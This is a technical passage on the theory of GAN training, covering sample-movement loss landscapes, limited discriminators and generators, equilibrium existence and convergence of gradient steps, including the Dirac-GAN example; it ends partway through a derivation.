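Moving samples is a harder problem than changing their probabilities, even when the generator can move each sample independently. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, point out that the GAN objective's convexity in $p_g$ does not carry over to the samples' positions. The average of any function over the generated samples is linear in their probabilities but generally not convex in their positions.

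Their smallest example has two real and two generated samples, with an optimal discriminator. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence that corresponds to their values, and a second loss that compares samples in pairs.

| Generated samples | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on each real example | 0 | −0.693 |
| Both on the same real example | 0.216 | −0.347 |
| One on a real example, one elsewhere | 0.347 | −0.347 |
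| Both elsewhere | 0.693 | 0 |

When both samples are on the same real example, one of them has to move to the other example. The divergence rises from 0.216 to 0.347 as soon as that sample leaves and falls to zero only when it arrives. If probability could flow directly from one example to the other, the divergence would fall throughout, reaching 0.034 at the halfway point, where the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

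For $n$ distinct real examples and $n$ generated samples, Sun and colleagues prove that any arrangement in which every sample is on a real example and at least two samples share one is a bad local minimum. There are $n^n-n!$ such arrangements, which is 2 for $n=2$ and almost ten billion for $n=10$. The result also holds for the hinge and least-squares losses.

The basins can be shallow even if there are many of them. When two samples share an example, moving one of them away raises the divergence by only $0.26/n$, or 0.003 for 100 samples. Noise in training could easily overcome such a barrier. Sun and colleagues also expect a good starting point, longer training, wider networks and careful tuning to reduce the problem.

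Their remedy is to pair each generated sample $y_i$ with a real example $x_i$ and to train the discriminator to score the real one higher:

$$\min_{y}\;\sup_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{1}{1+e^{f(y_i)-f(x_i)}} .$$

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced this loss earlier, and some later GANs use it too. Suppose both generated samples, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are on $x_1$. The pair $(x_1,y_1)$ contributes $\log\tfrac12$, since the two scores must be equal. The discriminator can separate $x_2$ from $y_2$ perfectly, so that pair contributes 0, and the average is $-0.347$. If $y_2$ then moves away from $x_1$, the loss stays the same until $y_2$ reaches $x_2$, where it drops to $-0.693$. Sun and colleagues prove that, from every arrangement, the samples can move continuously to the solution without the loss ever rising.

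Pairing thus removes the barriers but leaves flat stretches, where the loss gives no direction. The paper notes that an algorithm may not find a path even when one exists. The proof also lets the discriminator be any continuous function. It extends to networks only if they are expressive enough and the generator's weights can reproduce any continuous movement of its samples. The Wasserstein GAN also compares real and generated scores by their difference, but the theorem does not cover it because its objective is unbounded without the slope limit.

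In a test with two clusters at 0 and 4, the standard GAN got stuck in the predicted state. All its samples gathered near 0, and the discriminator's output was about $\tfrac13$ there and 1 at the other cluster, which are the optimal values for this collapse. The paired version escaped after 800 iterations, about three times faster.

The benefit varied on images. Sun and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of real and generated images and is lower for better generators.

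| Dataset and network | Standard loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 49.1 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, spectral normalisation | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-10, residual at quarter width, spectral normalisation | 45.2 | 31.3 |
| STL-10, convolutional | 50.4 | 52.5 |

Spectral normalisation limits how strongly each layer of the discriminator can amplify its input, and thus the discriminator's slope. With spectral normalisation, the advantage of pairing on CIFAR-10 nearly disappears at full width, so pairing and slope limits may address the same difficulty. The large gain for the narrow network fits the theory, which predicts that narrow networks escape bad basins less easily. On STL-10 without normalisation, pairing made the result slightly worse.

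### A flow of samples that converges

Moving samples can nevertheless reach the data distribution if both distributions have densities, as they do in the flow of Huang and Zhang, where samples follow the slope of an optimal discriminator. Written in terms of the ratio $r=p_g/p_d$, the flow obeys

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial t}=\frac{1}{2p_d}\,\nabla\cdot\big(p_d\,\nabla\log(1+r)\big).$$

This is a diffusion equation, like the one for heat spreading through a metal bar. Generated probability spreads from places where the ratio is high to places where it is low, until the ratio is 1 everywhere and the total variation distance to the data distribution goes to zero. At the edge of a region without samples, the ratio approaches zero, the discriminator's output approaches 1, and the velocity can grow without limit, so samples can enter regions the generator has never covered.

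The proof requires the following conditions:

- The data density is positive everywhere, and its logarithm is bounded on every bounded region.
- The logarithm of the data density and its gradient have finite mean squares over the data.
- The initial generated density is at most some constant multiple of the data density.

Images that lie on a thin surface violate the positivity condition because their density is zero almost everywhere. Adding Gaussian noise would make the density positive. The last condition excludes some ordinary starting points. For example, if the data follow a Gaussian, a starting Gaussian with the same width but a different centre violates the condition, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in one tail. A narrower starting Gaussian satisfies it.

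The theorem gives no rate, and convergence can be very slow. For two well-separated modes in one dimension, the equation implies that a small imbalance between them halves in a time of about

$$\log 2\int\frac{dx}{p_d(x)},$$

where the integral runs from one mode to the other. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance, this is about 200 time units if the centres are 6 apart and about 310,000 if they are 10 apart. Samples have to cross the gap between the modes, and the flow keeps their density there in proportion to the data density, which is tiny. An update that changes probabilities directly has no gap to cross, so its speed does not depend on the distance.

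Ordinary GAN training departs from this flow in the least-squares fit, which ties each sample to its own target. Huang and Zhang illustrate the problem with six samples on a line. If the targets are far away, the weights may settle near a local minimum or saddle point when the samples are only halfway to them, and the resulting distribution can differ from both the old and the intended one. They suggest an error measure that compares the two sets of samples as wholes.

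The fit explains why training stalls better than why it diverges, though Huang and Zhang use it to explain the latter. Franceschi and colleagues show that a gradient step on the generator's parameters moves each sample by a weighted combination of the movements intended for all the samples, with weights given by the generator's tangent kernel. Because this kernel is positive semidefinite, the combined movement never increases the loss to first order. With an optimal discriminator and a smooth divergence between the generated and target distributions, a small enough step therefore cannot increase that divergence, though it may fail to reduce it. The divergence can rise only if the steps are too large or the discriminator is inaccurate.

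*One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) still uses squared-error fitting. It moves samples with a velocity derived from a smoothed transport problem, then fits a one-step generator to the moved samples. Its convergence guarantee covers the moving samples but not the fitted generator.

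## Limited networks: what remains of the saddle point

In practice, a discriminator's outputs cannot be set independently for every example, and a generator cannot produce every distribution. These limits change the game regardless of which algorithm trains the networks. A saddle point may not exist when the generator is limited, and even where one exists, the generator may not have learned the data distribution if the discriminator is limited.

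### The step that needs a free discriminator

The convergence proof by Chen and colleagues ends by showing that the saddle point is unique. When every discriminator output is one half, the derivative with respect to each $D_i$ is $2(p_d(x_i)-p_g(x_i))$. This must be zero, so $p_g=p_d$.

This argument assumes that the discriminator can change $D_i$ and nothing else. A network can only change its weights, and one weight usually affects the outputs at many examples. If the network outputs one half everywhere, the slope in a weight $w$ is

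$$2\sum_i\big(p_d(x_i)-p_g(x_i)\big)\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial w}.$$

The sum can be zero even when the individual differences are not, because it is zero whenever $\partial D/\partial w$ has the same average over real and generated examples. A network therefore imposes one condition per weight, rather than one per possible example as a free discriminator does.

The convex theory allows such limits. Chen and colleagues first state their constrained problem for outputs in any convex set, and only the convergence theorem requires each output to vary freely. If a smaller convex set contains the constant one half, that constant is still optimal and $p_d$ is still a valid list of multipliers, but other lists may also be valid.

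### Three points and a straight line

Suppose the data are $-1$, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the discriminator is a straight line, $D(x)=\tfrac12+a+bx$. Let the generator always output 0. The objective is then

$$\tfrac13\big[\log(\tfrac12+a-b)+\log(\tfrac12+a)+\log(\tfrac12+a+b)\big]+\log(\tfrac12-a).$$

This function is concave in $a$ and $b$. At $a=b=0$ its slope in $a$ is $2-2=0$, and its slope in $b$ is $\tfrac13(-2+0+2)=0$. The constant $D=\tfrac12$ is therefore the best straight line, and the objective is $-\log4$, the same as for a perfect generator. The generator cannot improve its objective because the discriminator gives every point the same score. The pair is therefore a saddle point, although the generator never produces two thirds of the data and its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data distribution is 0.318.

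Suppose the data are uniform on $-1$, 0 and 1, and the generator always outputs 0. An unrestricted discriminator would output $\tfrac14$ at 0 and 1 at the other two points. A discriminator based on a straight line $a+bx$ cannot do this, because no line is higher at both ends than in the middle. It can only compare means, so any generator on these points with mean zero forms a saddle point with $D=\tfrac12$, including one that outputs $-1$ and 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ each. Adding a term $cx^2$ gives the discriminator three free parameters for three points, and then only the uniform distribution forms a saddle point with $D=\tfrac12$.

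A Wasserstein critic limited to straight lines has the same weakness. It measures no difference between the data and the generator that always outputs 0, although the $W_1$ distance between them is $\tfrac23$.

### The nearest distribution with the right averages

Farnia and Tse generalise this to any convex class $\mathcal F$ of scores $T$. Up to constants, the best score in the class gives the generator the value

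$$\min_q\Big\{d(p_g,q)+\max_{T\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{p_d}[T]-\mathbb E_q[T]\big)\Big\},$$

where $q$ ranges over all distributions and $d$ is the divergence that the game would minimise with a free discriminator. To derive this, they exchange the minimum and the maximum. A minimax theorem permits the exchange because the expression is convex in $q$ and linear in $T$, and both sets are convex. Minimising over $q$ first then gives the familiar GAN objective.

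If $\mathcal F$ is a linear space, the discriminator can scale up any mismatch in averages without limit, so the inner maximum is either zero or infinite. Every score in $\mathcal F$ must therefore have the same average under $q$ as under the data. The generator minimises its divergence to the nearest distribution that meets this condition, which may not be the data distribution.

For the original GAN, $T$ is $\log D$, so the class of log-probabilities has to be convex, and convexity in $D$ is not enough. In the three-point example, a generator that always outputs 1 has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.318 from the data. If $\log D$ must be a straight line with $D\le1$, however, the generator's divergence from the nearest distribution with mean zero determines its value in the game. That distribution puts half its mass on $-1$ and half on 1, and the divergence from it is only 0.216.

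Slope limits give a class that is convex but not linear. With a suitably slope-limited discriminator, the original GAN minimises

$$\min_q\big\{W_1(p_g,q)+\mathrm{JSD}(q,p_d)\big\}.$$

One can think of this as moving some of the generated probability towards the data, with a penalty proportional to the distance moved, then adding the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the mismatch that is left. For the two parallel lines at offset $\theta$, the hybrid equals $\theta$ up to an offset of about 0.35 and does not jump as the plain divergence does. This is a reason to limit the discriminator's slope in the original GAN too, which helped in Stanczuk and colleagues' experiments. Farnia and Tse saw a similar contrast in GANs trained on bedroom photographs. With batch normalisation alone, the estimated divergence stayed near its maximum and the generator collapsed after about 110,000 iterations, whereas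 the estimate fell steadily with spectral normalisation.

Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, since the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. Farnia and Tse therefore enlarge the class to include all averages of its members, then prove that a finite number of networks can approximate any such average. Suppose the examples have $k$ coordinates and length at most $R$, and the scores have size at most $M$ and slope at most $L$. An equally weighted average of

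$$m=\frac{8M^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(k\log\frac{12LR}{\epsilon}+\log2\Big)$$

networks is then enough for an error of at most $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, $M=L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 22 million networks. The formula is only an upper bound, and Farnia and Tse take it as a reason to average several discriminators in practice.

The Wasserstein GAN's objective is linear in the critic, so an average of critics never does better than the best critic in it. The formula for the generator's value therefore holds without the enlargement for any class of 1-Lipschitz critics, convex or not.

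### How few examples can fool a discriminator

In the three-point game, a single output fools a discriminator with two weights. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove a general result of this kind. Let a generator produce only $m$ examples drawn from the data distribution, all equally often. If

$$m\ge\frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(LL_\phi\,p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

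then with high probability no discriminator with $p$ weights can raise the objective more than $\epsilon$ above its value for a perfect generator. Here $c$ is a universal constant, and $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the size of the two terms inside the averages. $L$ limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its weights, and $L_\phi$ how fast the terms change with that output.

For one fixed discriminator, the probability that its average over the $m$ examples is far from its average over all the data shrinks exponentially with $m$. The proof then covers the space of weights with a finite grid, fine enough that every discriminator nearly agrees with one on the grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $p$, so a sample size roughly proportional to $p$ makes the averages accurate for all discriminators at once.

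Giving the discriminator more real examples does not help, because the limit is its capacity. But without the constant and the logarithm, the required number of examples for a million weights and $\epsilon=0.1$ is 100 million, far more than the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore does not predict the severe mode collapse seen in practice, though it does mean that a discriminator of this size cannot enforce variety on the scale of all possible small grey images.

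The same weakness protects against overfitting. An unrestricted discriminator can separate even two finite samples from the same continuous distribution, but for limited discriminators, Arora and colleagues prove that the distance between large enough samples from two distributions is close to the distance between the distributions themselves. Still, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a small distance can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

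### Limited classes that still identify the data

Some limited classes avoid this ambiguity. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, use discriminators that are 1-Lipschitz and have outputs between 0 and 1. Let $B$ be half the largest difference between average real and generated scores that such a discriminator can achieve. If no two examples are more than a distance $d$ apart, then

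$$2B\le W_1(p_d,p_g)\le2\max\{1,d\}\,B .$$

Each quantity is zero exactly when the other is, so $p_g=p_d$ is the only solution. This result requires the full class of such functions, but a network can represent only some of them.

For ReLU networks, *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for every $\epsilon$ there is an architecture whose best discriminator comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value against every generator in the class studied. A generator that is best against these networks therefore has a divergence within a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$ of the smallest achievable. The architecture depends on $\epsilon$, so no single network size gives exact identification.

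*Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) avoids the approximation by assuming smooth data on a unit cube. Its limited classes then contain a generator that reproduces the data exactly and an optimal discriminator for every generator. The generators are smooth, invertible maps whose outputs have positive density throughout the cube, which excludes images that lie near a thin surface.

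In general, such conditions hold only approximately, and the errors add up. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the total error by four terms: one for the generator's limits, one for the discriminator's, one for the finite sample of data, and one for the finite sample of noise.

### Mixtures of generators

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies at which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a zero-sum game such as the original GAN, it is the same as a saddle point. A generator that produces the data distribution exactly forms an equilibrium with a constant discriminator, but if the generator cannot produce that distribution, there may be no equilibrium.

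Arora and colleagues give a simple example with three real points, equally spaced on a circle and equally likely. The generator always outputs a single angle $\theta$. The discriminator is a narrow bump of height 1 centred at an angle $\varphi$, and the objective is the discriminator's average on the data minus its value at $\theta$. The discriminator can always bring the objective to about $\tfrac13$ by centring its bump on a real point far from $\theta$, and the generator can always bring it to about $-\tfrac23$ or less by setting $\theta=\varphi$, so no pair of angles is a saddle point.

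A generator that picks one of the three real angles at random does better, because it matches the data and so makes the objective zero for every bump. If the discriminator can also output a constant, that constant and this random generator form an equilibrium. Game theorists call such a random choice a mixed strategy and a fixed choice a pure strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but these may mix infinitely many networks.

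Arora and colleagues prove that a finite mixture is enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$. They assume that for any example, the class contains a generator that always outputs something very close to it. The discriminators must also be Lipschitz, and the terms of the objective must be bounded. The boundedness condition excludes plain $\log D$ but allows $\log(\delta+(1-\delta)D)$ with a small positive $\delta$.

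The proof starts from an infinite mixture of generators, sampled by drawing a real example and using the generator that outputs it. No discriminator in the class can distinguish this mixture from the data. By the same grid argument as before, $T$ generators drawn at random from the mixture also fool every discriminator with $p$ weights, where $T$ grows like $p/\epsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. At the equilibrium, the discriminator always outputs one half.

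A single, larger network can replace the mixture. It passes the noise through all $T$ generators and uses one extra noise coordinate to select one of their outputs. This takes one more layer and about $p^2/\epsilon^2$ weights, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

The generators in this proof amount to a list of $T$ memorised examples. The equilibrium exists because the discriminator is too weak to distinguish this list from the data, so the existence of the equilibrium is no evidence that $p_g$ is close to $p_d$.

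The generator at an equilibrium can even be unrelated to the data. *Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) presents a result that an equilibrium exists for a linear generator and a linear discriminator whose weight vectors have length 1. With one-dimensional data, one discriminator weight and squared scores, the objective is $\mathbb E[x^2]-a^2\,\mathbb E[z^2]$ plus a constant, where $a$ is the generator's weight. The generator's best choice is the largest $|a|$ that its bound allows, whatever the data are.

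Arora and colleagues also tested mixtures of five generators and five discriminators. On CIFAR-10, the mixture raised the Inception score of a convolutional GAN from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN with five times as many weights reached 7.34. Neither size alone nor the theorem, which requires far more than five generators, explains the gain.

### A generator that is too narrow

Mixtures matter because duality needs convexity on the generator's side as well. The average of two distributions is always a distribution, so an unrestricted $p_g$ ranges over a convex set. But the distributions that a network can produce may not form a convex set. For example, a generator that can only produce single bell curves cannot produce an equal mixture of two distant ones. The value of the game can then depend on whether the minimisation over generators or the maximisation over discriminators comes first.

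*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that even very simple GAN games can have no saddle point. In its one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN example, the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma>1$. The generator outputs $wZ+u$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian and $|w|\le1$. Its output can have any mean, but its standard deviation is at most 1, which is too small to match the data.

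The generator closest to the data has $w=1$ and $u=0$, and its distance from them is

$$W_1=(\sigma-1)\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

or 0.80 for $\sigma=2$. The best critic against it is $|x|$, because real examples are more common than generated ones in both tails. With this critic fixed, however, the generator gains by moving away from the centre. Shifting the bell curve by 3 lowers the objective from 0.80 to $-1.40$, although the true distance rises to 3.0. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the best critic against any generator in this game is a non-constant convex function, so the generator can always gain by shifting.

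If the critic has to move first, the value is zero. The data distribution is a standard normal distribution shifted by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2-1$. The data's average score is therefore an average of the scores of shifted generators, so at least one of these generators scores at least as high as the data. The gap between the two orders of play is 0.80 for $\sigma=2$. A mixture of generators with these random shifts would reproduce the data exactly and close the gap.

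The same theorem covers the original GAN and the other $f$-GANs of Nowozin and colleagues when the discriminator is unrestricted and the noise has the same dimension as the data. It also covers a GAN based on squared transport distance. The published version, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* (2020), limits the size of the shift and still finds no equilibrium.

Limiting the generator to a non-convex set can create a gap, but an equilibrium may still exist. For example, if the data are narrower than a standard normal distribution and the generator must have $|w|\ge1$, the best critic is $-|x|$. This critic gives higher scores to samples nearer the centre, so the generator with $w=1$ and $u=0$ cannot gain by changing $w$ or $u$.

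### Letting the discriminator react

Even without a Nash equilibrium, the game can have a best generator, the one that does best when the discriminator responds optimally. Game theorists describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other reacts. Farnia and Ozdaglar define a range of solutions between the two, using the objective

$$V_\lambda(G,D)=\max_{\tilde D}\;V(G,\tilde D)-\frac\lambda2\,\|\tilde D-D\|^2 .$$

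$V$ is the original objective, and a Nash equilibrium of $V_\lambda$ is called a proximal equilibrium. The discriminator can adjust to a change in the generator, but with a penalty for moving away from $D$. When $\lambda$ is very large, the discriminator can hardly adjust, and the definition approaches that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty, and the definition gives the Stackelberg solution. Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between two discriminators by the root mean square difference between their input gradients over the data.

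For the Gaussian game with squared transport distance and cost $\tfrac12(x-x')^2$, letting the discriminator react to the generator is enough to restore stability. If the best discriminator stays fixed, shifting the best generator by $u$ lowers the objective by $\tfrac12(\sigma-1)u^2$. If the discriminator follows the shift, the objective rises by $\tfrac12u^2$ minus a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2u^2$, so shifting the generator does not lower the objective when $\lambda\le1$.

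The theorem for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN is weaker. It assumes, among other things, that every real example is at least some minimum distance from its partner in the optimal transport plan, and $\lambda$ can be at most twice this distance. In the Gaussian example, real examples near 0 are very close to their partners, so the minimum distance is zero. Direct calculation with $\sigma=2$ shows that a small shift $u$ lowers the objective by about $0.40u^2$, while the critic's reaction recovers only about $0.27u^3/\lambda$. This game therefore has no proximal equilibrium for any positive $\lambda$.

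Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three types of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA for 200,000 generator steps: Wasserstein GANs with clipping and with a gradient penalty, and an original GAN with spectral normalisation. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six runs, the objective fell quickly and the images deteriorated. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered the objective, so training had not ended at one. This does not rule out an equilibrium elsewhere.

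They repeated the test with the proximal objective at $\lambda=0.1$, giving the discriminator 50 steps to adjust. The objective and the images now changed little, except that the objective still fell for the gradient-penalty GAN on CelebA, by about a third as much as before. This test is milder because a discriminator that can adjust also stops the generator from exploiting its errors. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) uses the same idea to measure how close a trained GAN is to such a solution.

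Training on the proximal objective also improved Inception scores on CIFAR-10, from 4.16 to 4.56 for one Wasserstein GAN with clipping and from 2.52 to 4.23 for a larger one. But proximal training used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with five in ordinary training, so the extra steps may account for part of the gain.

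## Gradient steps on network weights: when training converges

Even if a saddle point exists and both networks can represent it, gradient descent on the weights may fail to reach it. Whether the function-space guarantees still hold depends on how a weight update changes the networks' outputs.

### From weight steps to output steps

Let the vector $D$ hold the discriminator's outputs for all $n$ examples, and let $s$ hold the slope of the objective in each output. In function space, a gradient step changes the outputs by $\alpha s$. For a network, the Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives $\partial D_i/\partial w_j$, which gives the response of every output to every weight. By the chain rule, the objective's slope in the weights is $J^{\mathsf T}s$, so a gradient step changes the weights by $\alpha J^{\mathsf T}s$ and the outputs by

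$$\Delta D\approx J\,\Delta w=\alpha\,JJ^{\mathsf T}s .$$

This is the function-space step multiplied by the matrix $K=JJ^{\mathsf T}$. For an infinitely wide network, $K$ is the neural tangent kernel that Franceschi and colleagues used. The same calculation applies to the generated probabilities if they change smoothly with the generator's weights.

Suppose that for two similar images

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

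If the objective rises with both outputs, $s=(1,1)$, the step raises each output by $1.9\alpha$. If it rises with the first and falls with the second, $s=(1,-1)$, the step raises the first by only $0.1\alpha$ and lowers the second by the same amount. This discriminator therefore separates the two images 19 times more slowly than it raises both outputs together.

For a single player, the matrix does little harm, since $K$ has no negative eigenvalues and a small step never makes the objective worse. In a game this is not enough, because the convergence proofs track the distance to the saddle point, and $K$ can turn a step that shortens this distance into one that lengthens it. If the matrices $K_D$ and $K_G$ of the two networks are constant and positive definite (they shrink no direction to zero), a weighted distance solves the problem:

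$$V=(D-D^*)^{\mathsf T}K_D^{-1}(D-D^*)+(p_g-p_d)^{\mathsf T}K_G^{-1}(p_g-p_d).$$

For very small steps, the matrices cancel in the rate of change of $V$, leaving the same expression as for the ordinary distance in function space. That expression is never positive, so such matrices change the speed of convergence but do not prevent it. Because probabilities always sum to one, $K_G$ maps one direction to zero, but convergence does not require movement in that direction.

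If the matrices change during training, $V$ gains extra terms that can have either sign, and the proof fails. The matrices hardly change close to the solution, which is why many results for networks are local.

If $K$ is singular, the weights can stop moving while the outputs are still wrong, because $Ks$ can be zero when $s$ is not. The straight-line discriminator that could only compare means is an example. The rank of $K$ is at most the number of weights, so $K$ is always singular on the set of all small grey images, which has more members than the network has weights. On a training set of 60,000 examples, $K$ can be nonsingular if the network has more weights than examples.

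### Hidden convexity

A game has hidden convexity if it is convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that gradient steps on weights can solve such games. Their objective has the form

$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,H)-I_3(H),$$

where $F$ and $H$ are the outputs of the minimising and the maximising network. The theorem has five main conditions:

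- $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward by at least a fixed amount $\mu$ in every direction.
- $I_2$ is bilinear, a weighted sum of products of one network's outputs with the other's.
- Each network has one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and small random Gaussian starting weights.
- The hidden layers have a width of at least order $\mu^2n^3/d$, up to logarithmic factors, for $n$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each.
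- A saddle point exists.

With high probability, alternating gradient steps of suitable fixed sizes then converge exponentially fast to a saddle point.

The proof starts from an inequality for one player. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, so that $\sigma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. For a loss $I$ that is strongly convex in the outputs,

$$\|\nabla_wI\|^2=s^{\mathsf T}Ks\;\ge\;\sigma^2\|s\|^2\;\ge\;2\mu\sigma^2\,(I-I_{\min}).$$

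When $\sigma$ is positive, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds, so the gradient on the weights can vanish only at the global minimum. Earlier work had shown that alternating steps converge when both players satisfy this inequality. A Jacobian with a smaller $\sigma$ weakens the inequality, since halving $\sigma$ reduces the constant to a quarter.

The remaining task is to show that $\sigma$ stays away from zero. For a wide network with random weights, $\sigma$ is large at the start with high probability, and it stays large within some radius of the starting weights. To show that training never leaves this region, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider the first step that would leave it. Up to that point the inequality holds, so the steps shrink geometrically and their total length is at most a multiple of $\sqrt{P_0}$, where $P_0$ measures how far the starting point is from equilibrium.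 For wide enough networks this length is smaller than the radius, so no step leaves the region. As they note, the argument implies that training begins mildly close to equilibrium.

For the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, the required width $n^3/d$ is about 70 billion hidden units, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor $\mu^2$.

### Whether a GAN fits the theorem

The paper's appendix lists GANs among its examples of hidden convexity, but it describes the generator by its probabilities $p_\theta(x)$ instead of its samples. The objective is then linear in $p_\theta(x)$ and concave in $D(x)$, as in Chen and colleagues' Lagrangian. This form therefore has hidden convexity, but the theorem also has other conditions.

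The earlier recoding $E=\log(1-D)$ turns the coupling term $p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ into a product of two outputs, $p_g(x)E(x)$. It also gives the discriminator the strongly concave term that the theorem requires, at least for examples in the data.

The generator's side is harder to repair because the objective is linear in $p_g$, with no strongly convex term. Adding a penalty $\tfrac\epsilon2\sum_i p_g(x_i)^2$ would supply one but also move the solution. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the multiplier for a point with data probability 0.5 would settle at 0.457 instead of 0.5.

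The networks of an actual GAN do not have these outputs either. In the theorem, both networks receive fixed inputs and interact only through the objective, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes the generator's sample $G(z)$ as its input, which couples the networks through $D(G(z))$. If we treat the sample's position as the generator's output, we lose hidden convexity, because the GAN objective is generally not convex in sample positions. The theorem therefore covers a game closely related to GAN training, but not GAN training itself.

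### Stability near the solution

Local convergence results require less structure. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) shows that a GAN's objective need not be convex-concave in the weights even when both networks are linear. If the generator is $G(z)=uz+v$ and the discriminator's raw score is $a(x)=wx+b$, the generator's loss is the average of $-\log(1+e^{w(uz+v)+b})$. This loss is concave in $u$ and $v$, and minimising a concave function is difficult in general.

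They nevertheless prove that the solution attracts all nearby weights under certain conditions. Let $e$ and $\delta$ be the small errors in the discriminator's and the generator's weights. For very small simultaneous steps on the original GAN,

$$\dot e=-Qe-B\delta,\qquad\dot\delta=B^{\mathsf T}e,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_d}\big[\nabla_wa(x)\,\nabla_wa(x)^{\mathsf T}\big].$$

$Q$ measures how strongly changes in the discriminator's weights affect the scores of real examples. $B$ measures how changes in the generator's weights affect the discriminator's gradient.

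The total squared error $\|e\|^2+\|\delta\|^2$ changes at the rate $-2e^{\mathsf T}Qe$, because the terms with $B$ cancel. If $Q$ is positive definite, the total can stay constant only while $e=0$. Keeping $e=0$ requires $B\delta=0$, which implies $\delta=0$ if the discriminator can detect every change in the generator. The errors therefore decay exponentially. This is the invariance argument from function space, with weights in place of outputs and probabilities.

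The main conditions of Nagarajan and Kolter are the following:

- The generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator's raw score is zero on the data.
- The loss is strictly concave in the score, which excludes the Wasserstein GAN.
- $Q$ and $B$ are non-degenerate, except in directions that lead to equivalent solutions.
- Near the solution, the generator's samples cover the same region as the data.

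They also give an alternative to the first condition for generators that cannot match the data, but it requires a discriminator that is linear in its weights and still scores all the data as zero. The result also covers the non-saturating loss, which has the same linearized equations at the solution. For the Wasserstein GAN, they show that training can cycle forever.

### The Dirac-GAN

The condition that the samples cover the same region as the data is the hardest to meet for images, which seem to lie near a thin surface. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show what can happen without it. In their Dirac-GAN, all the data are at the point 0 and the generator always outputs a single number $\theta$. The discriminator's raw score is $a(x)=\psi x$, so each network has one weight. With $D=1/(1+e^{-\psi\theta})$ as the discriminator's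 output for the generated sample, the original objective is $-\log2-\log(1+e^{\psi\theta})$, and very small steps obey

$$\dot\psi=-D\,\theta,\qquad\dot\theta=D\,\psi .$$

The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$. Linearizing the equations there gives eigenvalues $\pm\tfrac12i$ for the original GAN and $\pm i$ for the Wasserstein GAN, whose objective is $-\psi\theta$. These eigenvalues are imaginary, so the linear approximation rotates without damping. The full equations do not converge either, because $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant. If the sample starts to the right of the data, the discriminator's score begins to slope upward to the left, and the sample moves left. The slope is steepest when the sample reaches the data, so the sample keeps moving left past it.

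Simultaneous steps make the circles grow. In the original GAN, each round multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1+\alpha^2D^2$, so with a step size of 0.1 the distance doubles in about 555 rounds near the solution. In the Wasserstein GAN it doubles in 139 rounds, as in the two-point game. With alternating steps, the circles neither grow nor shrink in the linear approximation. The only effect of taking five discriminator steps per round instead of one is to shorten a full turn of the original GAN from 126 rounds to 56.

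For any sample to the right of the data, a steeper downward slope always improves the original objective, so no best $\psi$ exists and the discriminator cannot be trained to its optimum. A Wasserstein critic with a slope limit has an optimum, but the optimal slope jumps at the solution, as in the two-point game.

Mescheder and colleagues found that the non-saturating loss makes the continuous flow converge, but extremely slowly. Near the solution, the squared distance to it, $r^2$, falls on average at the rate $r^4/8$, so reducing the distance from 1 to 0.1 takes about 800 units of accumulated step size. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 cancel this progress once the distance falls to about 0.45.

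### Why strict concavity does not help here

The original GAN's logarithm damps the swings in function space but not in the Dirac-GAN. Suppose one example carries all the data probability, and the discriminator can adjust its raw score $a$ there directly. With $\delta$ as the error in the generated probability, the equations near the solution are

$$\dot a=-\tfrac12a-\tfrac12\delta,\qquad\dot\delta=\tfrac12a .$$

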